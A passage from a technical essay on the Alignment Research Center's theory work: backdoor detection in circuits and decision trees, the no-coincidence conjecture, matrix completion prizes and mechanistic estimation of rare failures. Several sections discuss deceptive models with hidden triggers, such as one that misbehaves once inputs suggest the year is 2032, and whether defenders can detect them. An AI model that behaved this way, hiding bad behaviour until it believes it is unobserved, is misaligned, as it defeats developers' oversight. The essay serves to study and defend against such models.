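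If so, the bilinear groups may be weaker than the constructions require, but nobody outside can tell yet. The weakness might affect only some curves. Obfuscation requires each problem to resist attacks of up to 2^(λ^c) steps for some c above zero, where λ measures the size of the instance. This is a weaker requirement than the best attack taking fully exponential time, so a faster attack could leave it intact.

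The assumptions about noisy equations have held up better. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reviews a separate set of results published by Anthropic. These include a quantum attack on lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has also led to slightly subexponential classical attacks on such problems. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, the type behind ordinary learning with errors.

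Researchers have also proposed obfuscators that avoid elliptic curves and might resist quantum computers. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several. One relies on a structured-lattice problem called NTRU and a newly proposed assumption, so its assumptions have been studied less than those behind the 2020 construction.

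One-way functions look safe by comparison. The joint statement says that the new US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Those standards include signature schemes, and if any of these schemes is secure, one-way functions exist.

The impossibility theorem therefore remains valid, but support for its obfuscation assumption is less certain than it was in 2024. Breaking every known obfuscator would remove the evidence for that assumption without giving defenders a way to detect backdoors. ARC also suggests that the proof might work with a less powerful cryptographic tool.

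### Decision trees: a check that takes one evaluation

For decision trees, the defender needs neither learning nor voting. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, using each result to choose the next bit, until the path ends at a leaf containing the output. Christiano and colleagues consider trees with polynomially many leaves and equally likely inputs. Their defender runs the tree on the given input and rejects if the path is too long.

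A random input reaches a particular leaf k steps down with probability 2^−k. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and at depth k* in the altered one. Every input that agrees with the trigger on every bit tested on either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input, as they do on the trigger. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the total. Since the trees may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, at least one of the paths must be long.

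The trigger is unlikely to follow a long path in the original tree, because the attacker chose that tree before the trigger was drawn at random. For example, suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves, ε = 2^−60, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−30, which is less than one in a million. If the trigger's original path is shorter than 30 steps, its altered path must be longer than 30, so the defender rejects the trigger.

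The check takes at most a small constant times as long as one evaluation, because the defender only has to count steps. A learning-based defence also exists for these trees, but known learning algorithms generally need a number of evaluations that grows at least linearly with n.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output instead of testing the function on other inputs. Extending the idea to Boolean formulas is harder. One could look for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of bits, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simpler formula on only one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula first might expose the difference. Whether formulas are efficiently defendable in general was still open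 in the 2024 paper.

### What carries over to deceptive models

In ARC's analogy, f is a reliably cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and D is the training distribution. The trigger is an input that convinces the deceptive model that it is no longer in training.

The result for unlimited defenders initially looks encouraging. If training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training would probably encounter and remove any bad behaviour that made the two models disagree on much more than 1/d of inputs. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore fall in the range where detection is possible.

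However, ARC doubts that the defence itself would work against a deceptive model. The defence relies on the trigger being chosen at random, so that new samples are likely to miss it, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Learning a replacement model from scratch could also reproduce the deception, since a similar learning process created it. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions have the same problem if deceptive strategies are simple or general enough to count as normal.

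This objection seems to rule out the voting strategy as a safety method. It applies less to mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the computation that signals that training is over. That part would be active on the trigger and inactive on most training inputs. The decision-tree result shows that such a defence can require very little computation, though a tree's structure is far easier to read than a neural network's.

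The impossibility result is also an imperfect guide to ordinary training, which is very unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although trained networks are already hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. In the circuit proof, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano's reply to Benton about obfuscated circuits relied on a similar idea, that whoever finds the circuit can also find the key.

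ARC therefore proposes versions of the game that show the defender a record of the attacker's computation, or that limit how much the attacker can compute. Another version would let the attacker choose the trigger, provided it satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

In *Oblivious defense in ML models*, from the same year, Goldwasser and other colleagues changed the defender's goal. Their defender can only query the model and must produce an output that is accurate on average, without deciding whether a backdoor is present. They found efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. For functions with a few strong components in a Fourier decomposition, they can efficiently produce an entire clean model.

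## Two precisely stated problems: polynomial time for one, nearly linear time for the other

The backdoor theorem concerns circuits that an attacker has made hard to read, whereas ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture covers circuits in general. Under the conjecture, if a circuit has a property so rare that it looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a short explanation that helps a computer recognise the circuit as special. The conjecture allows any polynomial running time. In 2023 ARC also offered prizes for two matrix problems, where it required nearly linear time, meaning time proportional to the work of computing the explanation, up to logarithmic factors.

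### The coincidence and its verifier

The conjecture uses reversible circuits, in which different inputs to a gate always give different outputs, so no information gets lost. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n bits in and 3n bits out. Call C zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that reads C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

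- For every zero-avoiding circuit, some π of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

ARC suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three, and each gate is a random one of the 40,320 permutations of the eight possible values of three bits.

Zero-avoiding circuits should be extremely rare. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random permutation, each of them would lead to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^−n. The probability that none of them does is about

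(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20 this is about 10^−455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the suggested form with n = 20, so we would not expect any to be zero-avoiding by chance. Yet some are, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that every zero-avoiding circuit has some feature that V can check with the help of a short π.

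This estimate assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations, which is unproven. In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, Gay, He and colleagues (2025) prove the weaker statement that in deep enough random circuits, the outputs on any k inputs are nearly independent. Near-independence of pairs is enough to reduce the probability to around 2^−n, or one in a million for n = 20.

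The choice of gates also matters. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps all zeros to all zeros and is never zero-avoiding. If random circuits were built only from Toffoli gates, V could reject all such circuits and accept everything else, and the conjecture would be trivially true.

ARC first tried ordinary circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the supposed coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. But deep random circuits of ordinary gates mostly output a constant regardless of their input, so it is no surprise when one never produces a particular output. ARC then chose reversible circuits, whose gates prevent this collapse to a constant.

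### An unlimited verifier, and NP = coNP

With unlimited computation, V can run C on all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros and accept if no output ends in n zeros. V then accepts every zero-avoiding circuit and rejects all others, which make up far more than 99% of random circuits. This makes the conjecture trivially true, and V doesn't need π. For n = 50, this takes 2^100 runs, as many as exhaustively checking a network with 100-bit inputs.

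The length of π must also be limited. If π could be exponentially long, V could run for exponential time and its running time would still be polynomial in the length of what it reads.

The conjecture is closely related to the open question of whether NP equals coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For questions in coNP, every "no" has such a proof. The question "Is this circuit zero-avoiding?" is in coNP because a single counterexample proves that the answer is no.

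Deciding whether a reversible circuit is zero-avoiding is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. To show this, ARC converts an ordinary circuit D with n input bits into a reversible one. The reversible circuit takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If D(x) = 1, it changes nothing, so if z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros. The new circuit is therefore zero-avoiding exactly when D outputs 0 on every input.

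If NP = coNP, then every zero-avoiding circuit has a short proof that it is zero-avoiding, and V can check that proof. V accepts no π for any other circuit, so it satisfies both conditions and the conjecture is true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP. It would also prove that P ≠ NP, since P = NP implies NP = coNP. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* concludes that a refutation should be very hard to find.

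### What the 99% allows

ARC's researchers believe both their conjecture and that NP ≠ coNP. These beliefs are consistent because the conjecture allows V to accept some circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. If V had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. V may accept any circuit with structure that could make it zero-avoiding, provided that few random circuits have such structure.

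For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n. Only 2^n settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^−n. The chance that none does is (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n), or about 37%. If π lists the unchanged bits, V can accept every circuit of this type, even though about 63% of them aren't zero-avoiding. A verifier that made no mistakes would have to distinguish the zero-avoiding circuits from the rest.

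The 99% figure was chosen for convenience, and ARC suspects that "all but an exponentially small fraction" would also work. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows how to raise the figure, under an additional assumption that its author considers plausible. The method combines V with a second check that runs V on a translated version of the circuit. Each round reduces the share of wrongly accepted circuits by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 10%, 88 rounds reduce the share from one in a hundred to one in a million.

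But each round can also increase the exponent in the bound on V's running time. If the translation takes quadratic time, the exponent doubles every round. After 88 rounds it is about 3 × 10^26 times its original value, although the verifier still runs in polynomial time by the usual definition.

### Reasons for belief and doubt

The main argument for the conjecture is the intuition that something so unlikely needs a reason. There is also a little experimental evidence. Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, reports that when ARC generated small zero-avoiding circuits at random, the reason was obvious from looking at them. This is weak evidence about large circuits, because small ones may have no room for a less obvious reason.

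According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. In the October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suspects that a network with such an unlikely property might typically have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

Obfuscation alone would not refute the conjecture, because π can contain the original, readable circuit and the random choices used to obfuscate it. V can then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. A counterexample would have to be a circuit with no short record of how it was produced.

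Another objection is that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. A simple program may halt after exactly 100 steps, and the only explanation is that running it gives that result. Jacob Hilton of ARC replies that the principle applies only to events too unlikely to occur by chance among the number of cases considered. Ten bits can specify 1,024 cases, so about ten of them should show a 1% coincidence by chance. ARC chose the zero-avoiding property because the expected number of chance cases is far below one. This answers the objection, but it does not establish the disputed claim that every exception has a short explanation.

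Nobody can refute the conjecture by presenting a family of circuits together with a proof that they are all zero-avoiding, because that proof could serve as π. Neyman points out that an indirect refutation is still possible, by showing that every V misses some circuit without identifying which one. Even if the conjecture is true, ARC expects that nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by luck. The researchers think it is more realistic to find a specific V that probably works.

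Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, set up the same question for random neural networks. In the version from Aaronson's talk, a network takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers, and the coincidence is that no input makes all n numbers negative. The estimated probability of this is again e^(−2^n). The conjecture printed in the paper has only n input bits, so the expected number of inputs with all-negative outputs is one. About 37% of random networks would then have the property, which is too many for the 99% condition.

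For such a conjecture to make sense, a random network's outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson find that very wide, deep networks meet this condition only if the activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies, has an average of zero over a standard normal distribution. This is true of tanh, but it is true of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, only if one subtracts about 0.4 from its output. In ordinary ReLU networks, the outputs on different inputs become more alike with each layer, much as deep random circuits tend towards constants.

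They do not settle whether the conjecture is true. If it is, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits too. The second inference seems less secure, because training doesn't pick networks the way random sampling does.

In June 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". The researcher's best guess about the form of π involves a series of programs. For example, the rules of a few board games, a training algorithm and a random seed form a short program that completely determines the weights of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, but running it means repeating the training. Longer programs that produce the weights faster might be more useful advice.

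The conjecture was apparently still open in early December 2026. That month, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had refuted a different ARC conjecture, about estimators that outperform random sampling.

### Filling in a covariance matrix

ARC's matrix problems came from its attempts to estimate quantities such as the variance of a network's output. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by an n × n matrix A, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. The matrix AAᵀ contains the variance of every output and the covariance of every pair of outputs. Computing it by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. An explanation π might compute only m of the entries, and the estimator has to fill in the rest.

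A valid completion must be positive semidefinite (PSD), which means no weighted sum of the outputs has a negative variance. Suppose three outputs each have variance 1, and the second has covariance 0.9 with both the first and the third. If the estimator fills in 0 for the missing covariance between the first and third, the variance of "first minus second plus third" is 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible. Only values from 0.62 to 1 give a PSD matrix.

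In May 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions, which *Prizes for matrix completion problems* states as follows:

- Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm determine in time Õ(nm) whether the matrix has any symmetric PSD completion?
- Given A and a set of m positions, with m at least proportional to n, can an algorithm find in time Õ(nm) a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those positions?

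Õ is like O, but also ignores factors that are logarithmic, here in n, the largest entry and the permitted error ε. An algorithm could treat a matrix as PSD if its smallest eigenvalue was at least −ε. ARC would also have paid for a proof, under any hardness assumption already in the literature, that no such algorithm exists.

Without the time limit, the question about AAᵀ is trivial, because AAᵀ itself is an answer. The question about existence is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard methods can solve to any fixed precision in polynomial time. But those methods need many rounds, and each round typically factorises a dense n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. Even checking whether one completed matrix is PSD takes about n³ steps by the usual method.

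ARC's target is an estimator that takes about as much computation as it took to produce the explanation π that it uses. Computing m entries of AAᵀ takes about nm multiplications, because each entry is a sum of n products.

With n = 10,000 and m = 200,000, the explanation covers an average of 20 entries per row, or 0.2% of the matrix. The target is then 500 times smaller than n³, but the logarithmic factors that Õ leaves out could use up that advantage:

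| Running time | Steps for n = 10,000 and m = 200,000 |
|---|---|
| nm | 2 × 10^9 |
| nm · log₂ n | 2.7 × 10^10 |
| nm · (log₂ n)² | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| n³ | 1 × 10^12 |
| nm · (log₂ n)³ | 4.7 × 10^12 |

An algorithm with three logarithmic factors would have met ARC's target and still been slower than n³ at this size. Conversely, matrix multiplication in theory takes only about n^2.37 steps, which is 3 × 10^9 here and close to the target, but the methods that achieve this exponent have such large constant factors that nobody uses them.

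### What the contest changed

Nobody solved either problem. *Matrix completion prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists three awards of $500 for partial progress. Elad Hazan solved a related problem, Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos contributed an analysis, and Shalev Ben-David showed how to reduce the task to computing the gamma 2 norm. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution. It guessed that an algorithm's running time could depend polynomially on the precision, but not logarithmically as the prize required.

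*Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) later presented solutions with a polynomial dependence on 1/ε. How much this matters depends on the required precision. For ε = 10^−6, log₂(1/ε) is about 20, while 1/ε is a million. If the running time were nm/ε, the example would take 2 × 10^15 steps, or 2,000 times n³. For ε = 0.01, it would take 2 × 10^11 steps, or a fifth of n³.

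ARC responded by weakening its requirements for a good estimate. The estimator may now start with an invalid completion, meaning one that gives some weighted sums a negative variance, and correct it when someone asks about one of those sums and supplies a proof that its variance isn't negative. In the example with three outputs, it could keep the guess of 0 until someone asks about "first minus second plus third", and then raise it to at least 0.3.

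A theorem by Neyman led to a similar change. He proved that, unless P = PP, no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and also respect every proof that a quantity is non-negative for all inputs. (PP includes questions such as whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half its inputs, and is at least as hard as NP.) A fast estimator might still be able to respect a proof about one particular input.

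### Choosing between the bounds

Polynomial time has the advantage of hardly depending on the machine. A single-tape Turing machine may need about t² steps for a computation that takes t steps on a multi-tape machine. In the matrix example, 2 × 10^9 steps could become 4 × 10^18. A polynomial algorithm stays polynomial after this change, but a nearly linear one may not stay nearly linear, so anyone who sets a target such as nm must also specify the machine.

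Stating a problem in terms of polynomial time also connects it to existing theory. The argument from NP = coNP works because V may take any polynomial amount of time to check the proofs, even n^100 steps. If V had to run in nearly linear time, NP = coNP would no longer obviously imply the conjecture, and refuting the conjecture would no longer prove that the two classes differ. Evidence that a nearly linear algorithm is impossible usually has to come from narrower assumptions. For the existence question, ARC suggested showing that the task is at least as hard as multiplying dense matrices.

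A polynomial-time method may not be fast enough to use. With n = 1,000, ARC's random circuits have a billion gates. A verifier that takes time proportional to the cube of the circuit's size would need about 10^27 steps, while running the circuit once takes a billion. A proof of the conjecture would therefore not provide a usable method, although a refutation would rule out fast verifiers along with slow ones. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably true even if π must have nearly linear length. This stronger claim could be false even if the published conjecture is true.

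Failure is less informative for the matrix problems. If no algorithm meets the nm target, slower ones still exist, so the failure would show only that this kind of estimate takes more computation than the explanation behind it.

A polynomial limit is sometimes too loose to make a problem interesting. Before turning to circuits, ARC considered random graphs with three groups of n vertices and edges only between different groups. With n = 10,000 and a 1% chance of each edge, such a graph has about 3 million edges and a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A graph with far more than 10 million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence. A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles, so ARC required the verifier to run in time proportional to the number of edges.

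Under that limit, the no-coincidence principle for triangles turned out to be true. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, which are sums of products of matrix entries and are #P-hard to compute exactly. ARC decided these settings were too simple to test the principle and moved on to circuits, where brute force takes exponential time, so a polynomial limit is enough to rule it out.

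## Estimating a network's average output at the price of sampling

ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and its matrix problems limit computation by the size of a circuit or a matrix. In November 2025 ARC published the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that measures computation relative to a neural network instead. The conjecture is that an algorithm with a good explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in about the same time.

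### Why sampling misses rare failures

ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for training a safe model. The developer builds a detector that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. One optimisation process searches for an input distribution on which the detector's average output is high, while another trains the model to lower that average. Both processes need an estimate of this average, which is the probability of a catastrophe, but if catastrophes are rare, random samples will hardly ever contain one.

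Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18, so it takes about 10^18 random inputs to see one. At a billion forward passes a second, that is about 32 years. Someone who knows the three conditions and knows they are independent can estimate each probability from a million inputs and multiply the results, which takes about 3 × 10^6 inputs, or three milliseconds. Both estimates are rough, because each rare event would occur only about once in its sample, but using 100 times as many inputs in each method leaves the ratio the same.

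Most of the saving comes from treating the three conditions as independent, so the explanation has to be right that they are. If one input in a billion contained a trigger that made all three conditions true, the real probability would be about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. Three million random inputs would have only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but they would probably get some detail wrong, such as the name of the president. Instead, they could randomise the details they don't know, so that a tiny fraction of the articles are convincing. If three neurons each check a different detail and the model misbehaves when all three fire, an estimator that examines the weights could detect the danger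 even if nobody finds an article that triggers it.

### The first draft, clause by clause

Let M be a network's architecture (including the detector), θ its weights and x a random string of input bits. In ARC's first draft, there is an estimator G for every architecture, and for every θ there is an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|), where |θ| is the size of the weights. For every ε above zero, G must meet three conditions:

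1. It runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²).
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the performance of sampling. Averaging the outputs on N random inputs takes N forward passes and has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N. With N = 1/ε², this error is ε² times the variance. For a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, the variance is about 0.25, so with ε = 0.01 the typical error is 0.005.

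G depends only on the architecture, so any facts about a particular network have to come from π. The same π has to work for every ε. ARC limits the length of π because it wants to learn π alongside the weights, and updating π should take no longer than updating the weights. ARC also argues that it would itself be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its size allows. People don't need to be able to read π, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

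The accuracy condition is weak for very rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that an estimator that always outputs 0 is very accurate in absolute terms. If a catastrophe has probability p, this estimator's squared error is p², while the squared error of N samples is about p/N. Always answering 0 is therefore at least as good as sampling until N reaches 1/p, which is 10^18 forward passes in the example with three conditions.

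ARC's practical hope therefore goes beyond the principle. It expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. It doesn't claim this for all networks because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose only the first 10 bits of a circuit's input matter, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits are like coin tosses. An estimator with time to check m settings can use their true values and assume an average of 1/2 for the rest. Its squared error is then

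0.25 × (1,024 − m)/1,024²,

compared with 0.25/m for m random samples. The advantage is smallest at m = 512, where the estimator's squared error is a quarter of sampling's. That is a tiny gain beside the factor of 3 × 10^11 in the example with three conditions.

### When the explanation contains the answer

The first draft has a loophole, because π can contain the network's average output, which G can copy. For a network with 100-bit inputs and outputs of 0 or 1, the exact average fits in 101 bits. G would then be fast and perfectly accurate, although π contains no information about the network's structure.

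Researchers who write compact proofs avoid a similar problem by requiring a valid bound even when π is false. ARC instead makes G answer questions that π could not have anticipated. In its revised principle, the network's input has two parts, a context c and the remaining bits x. For a language model, c might be the beginning of a document and x the rest. The choice of π comes first, then a random draw determines c, and G has to estimate the average output over x for that context. The accuracy condition becomes

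E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x.

A π that listed the answer for every 100-bit context would need 2^100 entries, far more than the length limit allows. The repair works only when there are too many contexts to list. With a 20-bit context, the list would have about a million entries and would easily fit in the explanation of a network with a billion weights.

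G has to be accurate on average over contexts c, but not for every c. An architecture might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Since π can't depend on c, accuracy for every c would require G to analyse the hardest possible program without advice, which ARC considers too demanding.

Another architecture runs the weights θ as a program for at most a million steps. An estimator for this architecture would give ARC one for all the others, because a program can simulate any network. The estimator's time limit is O(1/ε²), since the million steps only contribute a constant factor.

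### What "mechanistic" excludes

The principle would be trivial without the third condition, because random sampling meets the other two. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, stated in its June 2026 research overview, is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the final output and to anything else computed from the network, including single neurons.

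Suppose π contains only the suggestion that a network's average output is 0. G runs the network on 100 inputs, and every output is 1. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would also give 1. For n = 100, that is about 8 × 10^−29. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this fact exists, but G is not allowed to answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

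ARC's overview also gives an example from number theory. The Liouville function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number. To estimate its average up to 2^30, both methods can evaluate it at the same 1,000 random numbers and add up the results. Sampling divides the sum by 1,000. The mechanistic method is based on the presumption that the values are unrelated and average to zero, so it counts the values it hasn't evaluated as zero and divides the sum by 2^30. If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size. The mechanistic estimate is almost zero, so it will typically be off by about that much, while the sampling estimate will typically be off by about 0.03.

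This estimator is mechanistic even though it chooses its 1,000 numbers at random. A mechanistic estimator may randomly select what it examines, as long as the results aren't used as evidence about what it didn't examine. If the presumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong, but ARC expects that π could then supply an argument to correct it.

Hilton says that a formal definition would make ARC's work much easier, but that few borderline cases remain. The researchers ask whether an algorithm found the reason for a pattern or merely assumed there was one, and they can usually agree on the answer. This may be enough to guide their own research, but it is a poor basis for outside scrutiny, because a critic who presents a counterexample has to rely on ARC's judgement about which estimators count. Hilton says the evidence for the principle consists of examples where it appears to hold, a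 lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning.

### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation that nobody can find has no practical use. In ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights θ. For every such T, there has to be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into π, with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

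The seed determines the initial weights and the random choice of training data at each step. E can therefore follow all of training and add to π as structure appears in the weights. The accuracy condition averages over seeds as well as contexts, so a few training runs may end with poor explanations.

If E takes exactly as long as T, the tax is 100%, which ARC considers small. But if E always took 50 times as long, the conjecture would still be true and the tax would be 5,000%. The estimates also take computation, and the developer would need a new estimate whenever training changed the model or the input distribution.

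The main version of the principle is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited computation. T can then search for the weights that are hardest to explain, and E can search for the most helpful π. ARC expects that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can produce a good enough explanation within the same limit. This formalizes Christiano's bet that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it.

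### The price of checking the explanation

ARC doesn't require G to check whether π is true, because training may select a network for an unusual property that it has by pure luck. For example, T might try many random settings of the weights and keep one whose average output happens to be very high. E can detect this and record it in π, but can't give G a short proof of it.

ARC also considered a version in which G does check π and may take longer, up to O(|θ| · Time(M)/ε²). The extra factor of |θ| compensates for this kind of selection. Suppose the weights are |θ| bits long and each setting gives a completely random function from N possible inputs to 0 or 1. One such function's average output typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.5/√N. The most extreme of all 2^|θ| functions differs by roughly √|θ| times as much, so its squared distance from 1/2 is about |θ|/N times the variance. Sampling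 has a squared error of ε² times the variance. This leaves two cases, up to constant factors:

- If 1/ε² is less than N/|θ|, G can answer 1/2 without running the function and still match sampling.
- If 1/ε² is more than N/|θ|, then |θ|/ε² is more than N, so G has time to run the function on every input.

The extra factor would make the estimate impractical for a large model. With a trillion weights and ε = 0.01, the limit rises from 10^4 forward passes to 10^16, even if |θ| counts weights rather than bits. At 2 × 10^12 FLOPs per forward pass, one estimate could take 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, about 60,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. ARC prefers the version without checking, partly because it doesn't expect anyone to have enough computing power to handle this factor. It also thinks the "train and explain" version needs a check less, because that version already guarantees accuracy for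 an average training run.

### What ARC can estimate so far

In the first case ARC solved, the task is to estimate the probability that a random direction in n-dimensional space is within 90 degrees of each of k given random directions. In two dimensions, if two given directions are 60 degrees apart, the answer is one third. The problem is equivalent to estimating how often all k outputs of a random one-layer network are active. The network's weights are untrained, so there is no learned structure for π to describe, and G works without an explanation.

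ARC's estimator processes the k directions one at a time. It starts with the constant function 1. For each direction, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 on the permitted half of space and 0 on the other half, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d. After the last direction, it computes the polynomial's average exactly. The degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, d is 3.

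A direct way to find the closest polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴. In the same example, that is 10^12 steps for each direction, whereas sampling takes 10^8. ARC found a faster method by writing the polynomials in a different basis. Its total running time is

O(k · (log 1/ε)²/ε²),

compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling. The estimator is therefore technically too slow once 1/ε exceeds 2^√n. If the hidden constants are 1 and logarithms are base 2, the two methods take equally long at about ε = 0.001 when n is 100, and at ε = 10^−6 the estimator takes four times as long. ARC mostly cares about cases where 1/ε is at most a fixed power of n, which stays below the threshold for large enough n.

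ARC also compared the estimator with sampling experimentally, but Hilton warns that the relative height of the two error curves is somewhat arbitrary. The comparison counted one random sample as equal to one term of the polynomial, although a term takes more computation. The estimator's error fell slightly faster as the number of samples or terms grew, so he expects it to outperform sampling eventually. The results support a claim about growth rates but don't show which method is faster at the sizes tested.

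In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to other quantities that are averages of a product of random factors, such as the number of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula and the permanent of a random matrix. Their estimators alternate between performing one step of the calculation exactly and simplifying the result so that it doesn't grow exponentially. The simplification keeps the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors.

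ARC has since proved a similar result for wide random networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. Handling trained networks would be the much harder inductive step. Compression might make that step possible. If structure always makes a network's description shorter, π could be a compressed version of the network with no structure left in it, and G could treat that version as random. ARC doesn't know whether an algorithm could find the compressed version in the time training takes.

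In 2025, ARC also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights. Here, π contains tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. The researchers thought the resulting algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity.

The principle has little support so far from realistic language models. In an earlier experiment, which Hilton describes, ARC compared methods for estimating how often a transformer would rank a chosen token first, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The transformers had one to four layers and about a million weights, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 forward passes. The best method that used the models' internal activations clearly beat plain sampling, but importance sampling,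 which draws the rare cases more often and then corrects for this, did even better.

This result doesn't contradict the principle, because none of these methods was mechanistic in ARC's sense. But the principle also has to cover clever sampling, because one can treat an importance sampling program as an architecture, with its random choices as the input x. The principle then implies, at least roughly, that some mechanistic estimator can match that program.

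### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

The missing definition of "mechanistic" led ARC to a stronger conjecture, whose failure Hilton and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026. They had hoped that some mechanistic estimator would always do strictly better than sampling, by a measure called cumulative squared error. This adds up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows from one sample's worth of computation to two, three and so on. For sampling, the total is the variance multiplied by

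1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

This sum grows like the natural logarithm of the number of terms. It reaches about 14 after a million terms and 28 after a trillion, and it has no upper limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the total finite.

The error has to shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the budget. Improving it by a constant factor is not enough, because a millionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. An error of 1/(t · ln t) is not quite small enough either, since its sum over t is infinite, but the sum of 1/(t · (ln t)²) is finite. The conjecture therefore amounts to a logarithmic speed-up over sampling. At a budget of a million samples, ln t is about 14.

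A speed-up of this kind could still be useless at practical sizes. If an estimator's squared error were 1,000/(t · (ln t)²) times the variance, the total squared error would be finite, but the estimator would be less accurate than sampling until t passed about 5 × 10^13.

ARC found mechanistic estimators with a finite total for several problems:

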